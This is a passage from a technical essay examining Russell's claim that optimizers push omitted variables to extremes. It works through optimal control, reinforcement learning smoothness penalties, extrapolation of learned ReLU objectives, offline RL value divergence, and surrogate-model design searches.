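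The choice of optimizer also affects which of many perfect solutions a network approaches. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that Adam and Muon favour solutions with large margins, though the margin is defined differently for each. Their results cover a class of smooth networks and assume that the direction of the weights converges. The proofs also omit the tiny constant that real versions of Adam add to avoid dividing by zero, and use an exact form of Muon.

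Implementation details can change which of several equally good solutions an optimizer chooses. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) found that Muon, with the approximations developers use, eventually chooses the same boundary as gradient descent on linear problems where the groups are separable. For a single example with features of 2 and 1 on the diagonal of a matrix, exact Muon gives the two features equal weight, while the practical version approaches a ratio of 2 to 1. The switch happens only when the slope becomes small compared with a constant whose default is one ten-millionth, so a real training run may stop long before then.

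### Whether neural networks contradict Russell

The AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope objects that Russell's claim is mostly false for deep learning, because the *parameters* of neural networks (their weights and other trained numbers) mostly don't grow to extreme values. He cites a theoretical result that, for networks with a standard kind of random starting values, the average change in a parameter during training approaches zero as the network gets wider. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the parameters in some normalization layers, which can grow into the hundreds. He also calls the example mostly irrelevant to his broader argument, that intuitions from classical optimization are a poor guide to human values and to how trained networks think.

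Pope's description of parameters fits the evidence on gradient descent and weight decay. But Russell's variables are features of the world that a system affects, such as a safety budget or a user's opinions. Parameters are the numbers inside the system that determine what it does, and most of them aren't omitted variables, because they affect the training loss.

Very small changes in parameters can still push a real-world quantity to its limit. Suppose a program sets the factory's safety spending at 40 plus the sum of 1,000 parameters, all starting at zero, and spends the rest of the budget on widgets. If orders are unlimited and training rewards only widgets, gradient descent lowers every parameter by 0.04, and safety spending falls from 40 to 0. With a million parameters, each would need to fall by only 0.00004 to have the same effect.

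Large parameters don't necessarily change anything in the world. Multiplying every weight in a logistic regression by ten makes its scores more extreme but doesn't change which group it assigns each example to.

Pope's point is also hard to apply to the world because, while a parameter with a slope of zero stays where it started, an omitted feature of the world may move if it shares parameters with something that affects the loss. Suppose the program that minimizes (*x* + *y* − 2)² also controls the music in the restaurant, and sets the volume to 5 + 3*x*. Training from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the volume from 5 to 8, even though the loss doesn't depend on the volume. This example doesn't favour an extreme, but it shows that an omitted variable can change even when the change doesn't improve the objective.

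Pope's objection refutes the idea that any optimizer will push a variable to a limit just because the objective omits it. Gradient descent has no general tendency to do that, and networks with billions of parameters show that heavy optimization is compatible with modest values for most of them. The objection doesn't refute the claim for variables that compete with the objective. If training can find a way to trade safety for widgets, the gradient points toward that trade as long as it yields more widgets, and how far training goes depends on its length and on what the network can learn to do. Finding out whether this has happened would require comparing the factory's safety spending before and after training, since the size of the parameters wouldn't reveal it.

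## Problems that unfold in time: controls that run at their limits

The factory sets its safety budget once, but many systems must adjust their controls repeatedly. A walking robot may adjust its motors a hundred times a second, and each adjustment changes the conditions for the next. Such systems often switch a motor between full power and full reverse, or a heater between fully on and off, with no settings in between. Optimal control theory explains when this is the best plan.

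An optimal control problem has a *state*, which is everything about the present that affects the future, such as a car's position and speed. It also has a *control*, which the system can set directly within limits, such as the car's acceleration. The objective is usually the sum of the rewards from each second of the trip. A solution gives the control at every moment.

Suppose a car is standing 100 metres from a stop line and has to come to rest there as soon as possible. Its acceleration can be anything from −1 metre per second squared (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). The best plan is full throttle for 10 seconds, which takes the car 50 metres and brings it to 10 metres per second, then full brake for 10 seconds.

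No plan is faster. After *t* seconds the car's speed can't be more than *t* metres per second, and with *t* seconds left it can't be more than that either, or the car couldn't stop in time. On a graph of speed against time, the curve for a trip of *T* seconds therefore lies within a triangle of height *T*/2. The triangle's area, *T*²/4, is the greatest distance the car can cover, so 100 metres takes at least 20 seconds.

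A control that is always at its upper or lower limit and switches between them is called *bang-bang control*.

### Pontryagin's principle

The Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students found the general rule behind this in 1956. Suppose the state *s* changes at the rate *f*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)*a*, where *a* is the control. Each second brings a reward *r*(*s*), minus a cost *c*(*a*) for using the control. Each part of the state also has a shadow price, *p*, which is how much the total reward would rise if that part were one unit higher at that moment. The *Hamiltonian* adds the reward now to the value of the change in the state:

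*H* = *r*(*s*) − *c*(*a*) + *p* · (*f*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)*a*).

By Pontryagin's maximum principle, the control in an optimal plan makes *H* as large as the limits allow at every instant. This splits the problem of planning the whole trip into a small problem for each instant, and the shadow prices connect these problems.

If using the control carries no penalty, the only term that contains *a* is *qa*, where *q* = *p* · *g*(*s*) is the value of one more unit of control. The problem at each instant is then to maximize *qa* with *a* between two limits. This is a linear program with one variable, so the vertex theorem applies. The best control is the upper limit if *q* is positive and the lower limit if *q* is negative. If *q* is zero, every control is equally good at that instant.

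For the car, the reward is −1 per second and *q* is the value of extra speed, measured in seconds saved. At the start, an extra metre per second would save about one second. Being a metre further along would save about a tenth of a second. With every second that passes, extra speed has a second less in which to carry the car forward, so its value falls by a tenth:

*q* = 1 − *t*/10.

This is positive for the first 10 seconds and negative for the last 10. It ends at −1 because the car would need another second to lose the extra speed. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so the fastest plan for this car never switches more than once, whatever the distance.

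Every optimal plan satisfies the principle but, as with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a plan can satisfy it without being optimal.

### When using the control has a cost

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out three cases for a control between −1 and 1:

- If the control costs nothing, the best control is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of *q*.
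- If the cost is the size of the control, |*a*|, the best control is 1 when *q* is above 1, −1 when *q* is below −1, and 0 in between. This is called bang-off-bang control.
- If the cost is *a*², the best control is usually somewhere inside the limits. Maximizing *qa* − *a*² gives *a* = *q*/2, so the control varies smoothly with *q* and reaches a limit only when *q* is 2 or more, or −2 or less.

To see the difference, give the car 25 seconds for its trip and ask it to minimize the total cost of accelerating and braking.

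| Objective | Best plan | Top speed, metres per second | Total of \|*a*\| | Total of *a*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least time | Full throttle 10 s, full brake 10 s | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Least total of \|*a*\| in 25 s | Full throttle 5 s, coast 15 s, full brake 5 s | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Least total of *a*² in 25 s | Acceleration falls steadily from 0.96 to −0.96 | 6 | 12 | 7.68 |

The control is at a limit for 10 of the 25 seconds in the second plan and never reaches one in the third. But a squared cost doesn't guarantee that the control stays away from its limits. If the car had only 22 seconds, the plan with the lowest squared cost would use full throttle for the first 3.1 seconds and full brake for the last 3.1.

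### What the car's objective leaves out

An objective that only minimizes travel time leaves out wear, energy and comfort. The fastest plan reaches twice the speed of the plan that coasts, so the brakes must absorb four times as much energy. Halfway through, the passengers go instantly from full acceleration to full braking.

The acceleration goes to its limits, but the wear, discomfort and speed do not. A driver who kept alternating between full throttle and full brake would wear out the car much faster, and the top speed of 10 metres per second is modest. The wear and discomfort result from the acceleration, so someone applying Russell's claim to a system like this should look first at what the system controls directly.

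An average can hide the fact that a control is always at a limit. The car's acceleration is at one limit or the other throughout the trip, but its average is zero, exactly the middle of its range.

The last small reduction in travel time also requires the largest increase in acceleration and braking. Allowing 21 seconds instead of 20 would cut the lowest possible total of acceleration and braking from 20 to 14.6. Minimizing time alone means giving up that 27 percent reduction to save one second.

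### When the principle doesn't settle the control

A control that enters linearly and carries no penalty for its use can still spend most of its time in the middle of its range. Suppose an air conditioner can heat or cool a room by up to 1 degree a minute, and the goal is to minimize the squared difference from 20 degrees, added up over the day. If the room starts at 17 degrees, the best plan is to heat at full power for three minutes and then keep the rate of change at zero, the middle of its range.

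While the room stays at 20 degrees, *q* is zero, because a tiny change in temperature in either direction makes almost no difference. Pontryagin's principle, applied to each instant separately, then allows any control. We know the control must be zero only because the room has to stay at 20 degrees. A stretch of time like this is called a *singular arc*.

Now suppose the machine can only heat or cool at full power. It can keep the room close to 20 degrees by switching between the two. Switching once a minute keeps the room within half a degree, and switching once a second keeps it within 1/120 of a degree. Faster switching always scores better on the objective, so the best result would require infinitely many switches in a finite time. This is called *chattering*. The objective doesn't include wear on the machine, so only the hardware's maximum switching speed limits the wear.

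Seyde and colleagues state that singular arcs can't occur if the system is controllable and follows fixed linear equations. This is true for minimum-time problems, such as the car's. But the air conditioner also meets both conditions, and it has a singular arc because its reward depends on the temperature. Whether singular arcs can occur therefore depends on the objective as well as the system's equations.

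### Robots that learned to use only the extremes

Few real robots have equations simple enough to solve this way, so engineers often use *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error to collect more reward. The program's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. For each motor, the policy usually produces a bell curve over the possible settings and randomly draws a setting from that curve.

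In 2021, Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip between the highest and lowest settings. They tested this with four training algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2) on eight simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a dog, a humanoid and a four-legged robot move. Six of the tasks had no penalty for using the motors.

The policies limited to two extreme settings generally did about as well as the ordinary ones. Many of the ordinary policies had also learned to use mostly extreme settings, even though they could use any setting in between. A two-setting policy trained to copy an ordinary one also performed about as well as an unrestricted copy, except on the humanoid task.

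The main exception, a cart-and-pole task whose reward penalized motor use, matches the theory. The two-setting policy could swing the pole up and balance it, but it kept incurring the penalty for full power where a gentle push would have been enough. The ordinary policy used extreme settings for the swing and settings near zero for balancing. Two other exceptions probably had more to do with training. With SAC, the restricted policies did worse on the cart tasks, where training could settle on a policy too early. With DreamerV2, which learned from images, they did badly at spinning an object with a finger.

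Adding a penalty for using the motors reduced the extreme behaviour, but when rewards were rare, the ordinary policies learned to avoid the penalty by doing almost nothing and never found the reward. The two-setting policies did find it, because they couldn't lower the penalty by moving less. On the four-legged robot, penalties made the movements smoother but could lower performance on the original task.

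These experiments support the explanation from optimal control, but they used simulators, where motors don't wear out. Equal rewards also don't show that extreme controls were necessary. If a gentler policy can earn the same reward, the training method determines which policy emerges.

### Extremes that come from the training method

PPO often gives a policy a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of its randomness, so that it keeps trying new actions. The policy draws each action from a bell curve, which covers all numbers, and a squashing function then maps the draw into the motor's range. A 2026 study tested how much it matters whether programmers measure the entropy before or after this mapping.

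Widening the bell curve always raises the entropy measured before squashing, and moving its centre has no effect. The entropy measured after squashing falls when many draws pile up against a limit, so the bonus then pulls the centre inwards. For the usual squashing function, the hyperbolic tangent, the pull equals the weight of the bonus times twice the average action, on a scale from −1 to 1. The pull is 1.8 times the weight when the average action is 0.9, and zero when the average is zero.

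He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, began with a simulated walker that had 80 muscles. Its policy drew actions from bell curves and clipped any that fell beyond the limits, and 89 percent of its actions were within 5 percent of a limit. With all the randomness removed, 84 percent were still that close, because the centres of most of the bell curves had moved beyond the limits. Changing how the simulated muscles responded made little difference.

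They then used the hyperbolic tangent and trained three matched versions, with three runs of each. They repeated the comparison in separately written software, on a simulated dog that had 38 controls and had to stand up. In the table, a flip is a jump from near one limit to near the other in a single step.

| Entropy bonus | Walker: actions near a limit | Walker: reward | Dog: actions near a limit | Dog: reward | Dog: flips per second |
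|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured before squashing | 71.4% | 13,829 | 45.6% | 470.5 | 4.71 |
| None | 29.8% | 16,011 | 23.6% | 464.1 | 0.82 |
| Measured after squashing | 18.8% | 15,539 | 5.3% | 594.4 | 0.06 |

The walker with the most extreme actions earned the least, so its task didn't require them. As with the factory's safety budget when there was money to spare, a setting in the software determined how extreme the result was. Penalizing the distance of each bell curve's centre from the middle also made actions less extreme. For the dog, two such penalties cut the share of actions near a limit to 0.2 and 2.5 percent, with rewards close to those of the version without a bonus.

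Three runs are too few to say which version earns the most reward in general, and the ranking differed between the two tasks. The experiments also cover only PPO in simulation. But they show that extreme behaviour in a trained robot is weak evidence that extremes are optimal.

### Penalizing abrupt changes

A control can be extreme without being jerky. The car's acceleration, for example, is always at a limit but changes only once. Rapid changes cause much of the wear on a real robot, and researchers have mostly dealt with them by penalizing the policy during training when its action changes too much from one moment to the next.

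In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) train the policy to keep each action close to the one it would have predicted a step earlier. They also penalize changes in the rate at which actions change. On six simulated tasks, this lowered a measure of rapid oscillation by an average of 43.3 percent with PPO and 27.9 percent with SAC. Rewards mostly held up, although the reward for a one-legged hopping robot trained with PPO fell by about 7 percent, perhaps because the robot sometimes needs to change its action quickly.

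*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler penalty, the squared difference between successive actions. The penalty's weight starts at zero and rises steadily during training, so the policy can learn what earns reward before it has to act smoothly. Across five tasks and two algorithms, the same measure of oscillation fell by an average of 63.2 percent, and the average reward rose in all ten combinations.

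Increasing the penalty gradually matters for the same reason that penalties on effort caused problems in 2021. When Ahn and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with SAC, applying the full penalty from the start made its movements even smoother but reduced its reward from 3,656 to 2,572. Increasing the penalty gradually raised the reward to 4,251.

An added penalty can't help a perfect optimizer earn more of its original reward. The increases therefore show that ordinary training hadn't found the best policy, and that some of the jerkiness was a fault in the learning. However, Ahn and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty partly by checking that reward hadn't fallen much.

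Smoothness does sometimes compete with the task. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) improved an earlier smoothness penalty by concentrating it on the situations where a policy is most sensitive to small changes. In 20 runs at each penalty strength, a four-legged robot rewarded for speed moved more smoothly but received less reward as the penalty grew. A developer can apply the test from the factory here by training with several penalty strengths and seeing at which one the reward starts to fall.

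Tests on real machines show why the omitted quantities matter. Ahn and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to reach a target and stay within 10 centimetres of it for a second. Without a smoothness penalty, the arm succeeded every time in simulation, but in reality it swung back and forth around the targets and succeeded on only 3 of 36. With their penalty, it succeeded on 26 of the 36. The unpenalized arm was a weak baseline, because they had also removed the penalties that developers usually include in the reward.

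Kobayashi and Yamanaka kept those usual penalties when they trained a real four-legged robot. Their method still made the robot walk more smoothly and use less energy, and it followed speed commands about as well. In a demonstration with sudden sideways commands, the ordinary version fell over, while the smoother one kept its balance.

A hardware limit can also determine the strength of the penalty. In *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, Li and van Kampen (2025) start with the maximum speed of an aircraft's control surfaces. Their program adjusts the penalty's weight based on how far the policy's changes exceed that rate. The weight then acts as an estimate of the limit's shadow price, so nobody has to guess it.

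### Decisions made in steps

Many systems choose from a short list of actions at each step instead of setting a continuous control. Like the earlier example of the chore and the goal, these problems are linear programs if the variables are the shares of time the system spends in each state taking each action. Calderone's tutorial *Network Optimization Visualizations* describes this formulation as well known.

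Suppose a machine is either cool or hot at the start of each hour. When cool, it can run fast, which earns 10 and makes it hot, or run slowly, which earns 4 and keeps it cool. When hot, it has to rest for an hour, which earns nothing. Let *F*, *S* and *R* be the shares of hours it spends running fast, running slowly and resting. The problem is to maximize 10*F* + 4*S*, subject to

*F* + *S* + *R* = 1 and *F* = *R*,

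with none of the shares below zero. The second equation holds because the machine must cool down as often as it heats up.

The objective and the constraints are linear, so some best plan is a vertex. There are two equations, so at most two of the three shares can be positive at a vertex. One vertex is to run slowly all the time, which earns 4 an hour. The other is to run fast whenever the machine is cool, which earns an average of 5 an hour and is the best plan. Both plans are *deterministic*, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. In general, a vertex has no more positive shares than there are states, which leaves one action for each state the system keeps visiting.

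The objective doesn't include the share of time spent hot, and under the best plan that share is 50 percent, the maximum possible. Suppose the owner limits it to 30 percent to reduce wear. The extra constraint allows a third share to be above zero, and the best plan becomes *F* = 0.3, *S* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.3, which earns 4.6. To follow this plan, the machine runs fast in three-sevenths of its cool hours. If it can respond only to its present temperature, it has to choose at random whether to run fast. With a clock, it could follow a fixed ten-hour schedule instead.

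A deterministic policy isn't necessarily an extreme one. If the machine had ten speeds, the best plan might always use the sixth.

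## When the objective is a learned neural network

The objectives so far have been formulas that a person wrote. Many systems instead optimize a score that a neural network learned from examples. A restaurant could ask diners to rate some dishes, train a network to predict the ratings from the recipes, and search for the recipe with the highest predicted rating. Whether that search ends at an extreme depends on the shape of the learned function, which nobody chose.

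### A function made of flat pieces

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through an *activation function*. A common choice is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

For a given input, some units have a positive total and are "on", and the rest are "off". As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its output is linear in the input. Inputs that share an on-off pattern form a region with flat sides. A network with *N* units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. With two inputs, the network's graph is a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges.

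Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, beyond some point on any straight line from the origin, the network's output changes at a constant rate. Each linear region is convex, so a line that leaves a region can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. The same argument works for straight lines that start elsewhere.

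### Where the highest score is

If every input has a lower and an upper limit, the feasible set is a box. The regions divide the box into flat-sided parts, and the objective is linear on each part. By the vertex theorem, each part therefore has a best point at one of its vertices. The highest-scoring of these vertices is a best point for the whole box.

That vertex may be a corner of the box, where every input is at a limit, or a point where several regions meet, with every input between its limits. It may also have some inputs at their limits and others between them. Optimizing a learned objective made of flat pieces therefore does not necessarily push the inputs to extremes.

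Without a box, either the network's output has a maximum, again at a vertex or tied with other points, or it rises forever along some straight line.

Finding the true maximum of a large network is difficult. According to *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Solvers can handle small networks exactly by adding an on-off variable for each unit. Most searches instead climb from a starting point and may stop at a nearby peak even if a much higher one exists further away.

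### A weight that the data say nothing about

Suppose the restaurant's network has a single input, the grams of salt in a dish, *x*. All the dishes that diners rated had between 0 and 1 gram, and more salt always got a better rating. The network has learned

reward = relu(*x*) − *k* · relu(*x* − 1).

Up to 1 gram, the second term is zero and the reward is *x*. Beyond that, each gram changes the reward by 1 − *k*. If real ratings peak at 1 gram, the network's reward peaks there too when *k* is 1.1, because it then falls by 0.1 per gram. If *k* is 0.9, the reward keeps rising by 0.1 per gram without limit.

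| Grams of salt | Reward, *k* = 1.1 | Reward, *k* = 0.9 | Reward, *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| 101 | −9 | 11 | 101 |

The three networks give identical outputs for every rated dish, so no test on those dishes could tell them apart. If the kitchen can add at most 10 grams, maximizing the first network's output gives 1 gram, while maximizing either of the others gives 10.

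Training can't determine *k* either, because *k* multiplies zero on every example. Gradient descent therefore leaves it where it started, as it did with the factory's safety spending. Weight decay, the usual precaution against large weights, shrinks *k* towards zero, which produces the last column. In this example, it makes the optimizer choose a saltier dish.

Rating a few dishes just outside the old range might not help. At 1.1 grams, the first two networks predict 0.99 and 1.01, a difference that ordinary variation between diners would hide. Ratings at 5 grams would easily separate the two networks.

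The first network's predictions can also be badly wrong and still lead to the right choice. If diners actually send back any dish with 2 grams of salt, a predicted reward of 0.9 is far too high, but the best dish still has 1 gram. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) argues more generally that success in this kind of search depends on ranking the best candidates correctly, and that accurate scores alone don't ensure this.

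### Omitted variables and mis-scored ones

Salt is an input to this objective, so Russell's sentence about omitted variables doesn't cover it. The network's scores are wrong for amounts of salt outside the data. But the diners' blood pressure is an omitted variable. If salt goes to 10 grams, blood pressure rises with it, as smoke did with the factory's output.

The two problems need different repairs, as with Dantzig's vinegar and bouillon cubes. Ratings of saltier dishes would correct the score for salt but wouldn't add blood pressure to the objective. Changing a variable alone in the model shows whether it is mis-scored or omitted, because an omitted variable doesn't affect the score.

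Some variables fall between the two. Suppose chilli is one of the network's inputs but none of the rated dishes contained any. The weights on chilli, like *k*, then keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. The objective formally includes chilli, but chance determines whether more of it raises or lowers the score, so an optimizer could easily choose none or the maximum.

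### How far is far enough

Hein and colleagues' argument doesn't establish how far from the data a network becomes linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* by training ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitting straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation in every case, so the networks became nearly linear almost immediately outside that range. Xu and colleagues also proved, for extremely wide two-layer networks, that the slope approaches its final value at a rate inversely proportional to the distance.

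A network trained on part of a curve tends to continue in a straight line past the end of the data. If the score was still rising there, it will probably keep rising, whatever the real quantity does. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond their training data.

The networks could extend linear functions beyond the training data, but only when that data covered every direction. If one input stayed constant in training, as chilli did, or if some inputs were always on one side of zero, the errors outside the data were much larger.

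Hein and colleagues studied image classifiers that assign a confidence to each class. They proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the confidence in some class towards 100 percent. To test this, they brightened images of random noise until the network's confidence in some class reached 99.9 percent. The median brightening factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images.

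Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so most of these images were not valid inputs. But when Hein and colleagues cut the values back to the allowed range, the networks were still more than 95 percent confident about at least 98.7 percent of the images. With a brightening factor of 28, this leaves about 96 percent of the pixel values at exactly their upper limit. Limiting the pixel values stops the score from growing forever, but the corners of the allowed region can still be far from any training example.

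Also training the networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise raised the digit network's median factor from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15, but left the factor for one of the colour networks at 9.9.

### Networks that level off

Other designs behave differently far from the data. The hyperbolic tangent, an older activation function, stays between −1 and 1, so the output of a network built from such units can't grow without limit. Many modern networks use *layer normalization*, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread.

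Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single normalization layer bounds the predictions of an infinitely wide network trained to convergence, when those predictions are averaged over the network's random starting weights. Without one, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without bound. The guarantee depends on the training process. They also showed that some networks with normalization fit the data just as well but have unbounded predictions, though ordinary training from random weights wouldn't be expected to find them.

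Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins, then tested them on proteins larger than any in the training data. Networks with normalization explained about 50 percent of the variation, compared with 31 percent for a network without it. On proteins of sizes seen in training, the scores were almost the same. The researchers caution that a bounded prediction isn't necessarily correct.

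A bounded score can still be highest at a limit of the variable's allowed range. The hyperbolic tangent of *x* never exceeds 1, but it rises everywhere, so over any range it is highest at the upper end. Levelling off limits how large the predicted score can become, but if the score keeps rising, however slowly, its maximum is still at the upper end.

### Actions that nobody tried

Errors of this kind cause particular trouble in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system learns from recorded behaviour without trying anything itself. Developers use it when experiments would be dangerous or expensive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system that overrates an action will eventually try it, get a lower reward than it predicted, and correct its estimate. An offline system can't make this correction because it doesn't try the action during training.

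Such systems usually learn a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. The training target for a recorded action is the reward that followed it plus the discounted value of the best next action. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, that "best" action may never occur in the recordings. If the network overestimates its value, the error enters the target and spreads to the estimates for earlier actions.

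Picking the maximum favours overestimates even when the errors average zero. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate is 1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages 0.998. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how this bias builds up over many updates until the value estimates explode.

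An invented example of a robot shows how linear extrapolation makes the problem worse. The robot's actions range from −1 to 1, and every recorded action was 0.5. No action ever earns a reward, so the true value of every action is 0. The network estimates an action's value as *w* times the action, and *w* happens to start at 0.1. A reward one step in the future counts for 99 percent of an immediate one.

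1. The action with the highest estimate is 1, with a value of 0.1.
2. The target for the recorded action is therefore 0.099, but its current estimate is only 0.05.
3. To match the target, training raises *w* to 0.198.
4. This also raises the estimate for action 1 to 0.198, and the next target is higher still.

Each round multiplies *w* by 1.98. After 20 rounds it is more than 85,000, although the robot has never received any reward. If the target used the recorded action instead of the best one, *w* would shrink by 1 percent a round. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) calls this self-excitation. It traces the problem to a strong link inside the network between its estimates for recorded actions and its estimates for extreme ones, and normalization weakens that link.

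The maximum can move to an extreme even without this feedback. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports an experiment in which the value networks learned only from recorded actions, with no maximum in the target. The researchers then searched for the action with the highest estimated value. The table gives the average size of the actions as a share of the largest possible size.

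| Data set | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | The same, with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When actions form a box centred on zero, only the corners have the largest possible size, so a value of 0.99 means nearly every motor is close to a limit. Normalization hardly changed this. The table doesn't show that these actions are bad, since full power is sometimes the best way to control a robot. But the recordings contained few actions this extreme, so the networks were trained on little evidence that such actions are better.

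As a remedy, the same paper proposes training the network to give the lowest possible value to actions hundreds of times beyond the motors' limits. The estimates then tend to fall as actions become more extreme. However, according to *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2024), some methods that lower the values of unfamiliar actions also make the estimates for familiar ones much too low.

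### Designs that only the model likes

Engineers often search for new designs with a learned model because a proper simulation or a laboratory test takes too long. They can then check the winning design and measure the gap between its predicted and real scores.

In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an optimizer designed a glider's wing for the shortest possible landing. A neural network called NeuralFoil predicted the forces on the wing and gave each prediction a confidence score. An established simulator, XFoil, checked the result. When the optimizer could ignore the confidence score, it found a wing with a predicted objective value 17 percent lower, but the wing's upper surface passed through its lower one. XFoil produced no answer at 92 percent of the flight conditions tested, and the median error at the rest was 13 percent.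 With the optimizer required to keep confidence high, the median error was 3.5 percent.

The same network, NeuralFoil, can be reliable in another task. *ShapeBench* (2026), a comparison of design methods, used five of them to minimize a wing section's drag across several flight conditions. For the best four, NeuralFoil and XFoil agreed on the final designs to within 0.5 percent, and XFoil gave the same ranking.

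The gap can also go the other way. In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026) trained four small ReLU networks on different sets of wing sections and used each to maximize the lift-to-drag ratio, starting from a shape with a ratio of about 0.6.

| Shapes in the training data | Predicted ratio | Simulated ratio |
|---|---|---|
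| 500 random variations, wide range | 6.43 | 6.62 |
| 500 random variations, narrow range | 6.73 | 6.94 |
| 50 existing wing sections | 4.87 | 5.84 |
| 500 generated shapes within the thickness limit | 8.26 | 7.72 |

A moderate search with an imperfect model can work well. Three of the four networks underestimated how good their winning shapes were, and every winning shape was far better than the starting one. The searches took small steps and penalized large changes, so they may not have come near each network's maximum.

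Longer searches over many variables are riskier. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lets optimizers and AI agents design aircraft wings with 38 variables, each limited to 3.5 standard deviations either side of the average. Together, these limits form a box with about 275 billion corners, and though they sound cautious for any one variable, each corner is almost 22 standard deviations from the average wing when measured across all the variables. A typical wing in the data is about 6 away.

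Most of the methods could use a learned model that took about a second per wing, compared with about 30 processor-hours for a simulation. The model was trained only on successful simulations, and it often predicted high scores for wings whose simulations tend to fail. Of 6,629 requests for a simulation, 4,009 returned no score. In about 41 percent of all requests, the software couldn't build the grid of points it needs to calculate the airflow. It could build the grid for 999 of 1,000 wings from the original data, but those had all been simulated successfully before. Yang and colleagues note that a failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is physically impossible, and some requests were repeats.

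A protein study gives a real example of the undetermined weight. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on the same measurements of a small protein with one or two mutations. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Their predictions agreed closely up to two mutations but diverged more and more as mutations were added, and some became too extreme to be plausible.

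Fahlberg and colleagues then made and tested thousands of the designed proteins. With five or ten mutations, nearly all the designs from the simplest networks bound their target better than the natural protein did. The success rate fell sharply with more mutations. More complex networks did worse individually, but using the median prediction of all 100 worked as well as using the simple ones. Taking the median helps because the networks make different accidental errors, so few of them will overrate the same design, but it can't correct an error they all share.

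### Text has no far distance

A wing's variables can take any value in a range, but a language model works with text, which is made of tokens from a fixed list that can't be scaled up. If the length is limited, the number of possible texts is finite, so the score must have a maximum, whatever activation functions the network uses.

A *reward model* is a network that scores a chatbot's answers according to what people are likely to prefer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question, and so found each model's exact maximum among those answers. Such an exhaustive search is hardly possible for longer answers. With a list of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion two-token answers, and each further token multiplies the number by 100,000.

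Almost all of these texts are unlike anything in the training data, so the highest-scoring one may be a strange string. Unlike a wing whose surfaces cross, that string is still a valid answer that a chatbot could give. The neglected tokens that Land and Bartolo found are one source of such strings. Length can also produce an ordinary corner solution. If a reward model's score rises slightly with each extra sentence, the highest-scoring answer is as long as the limit allows.

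## Deciding whether a value is extreme: the effect of units and scales

A chatbot answer that fills the whole length limit is clearly at an extreme. For other variables, whether a value looks extreme can depend on the units or scale. A value of 1,000 becomes 0.999 on the scale *x*/(1 + *x*), and Yudkowsky's enormous number of smiling faces can also be described as a tiny area per face.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a related objection to Russell's claim, saying that the idea of extreme values "isn't very well defined". The objection would succeed if "extreme" only meant a large number, because anyone could then make the claim true or false by changing the scale.

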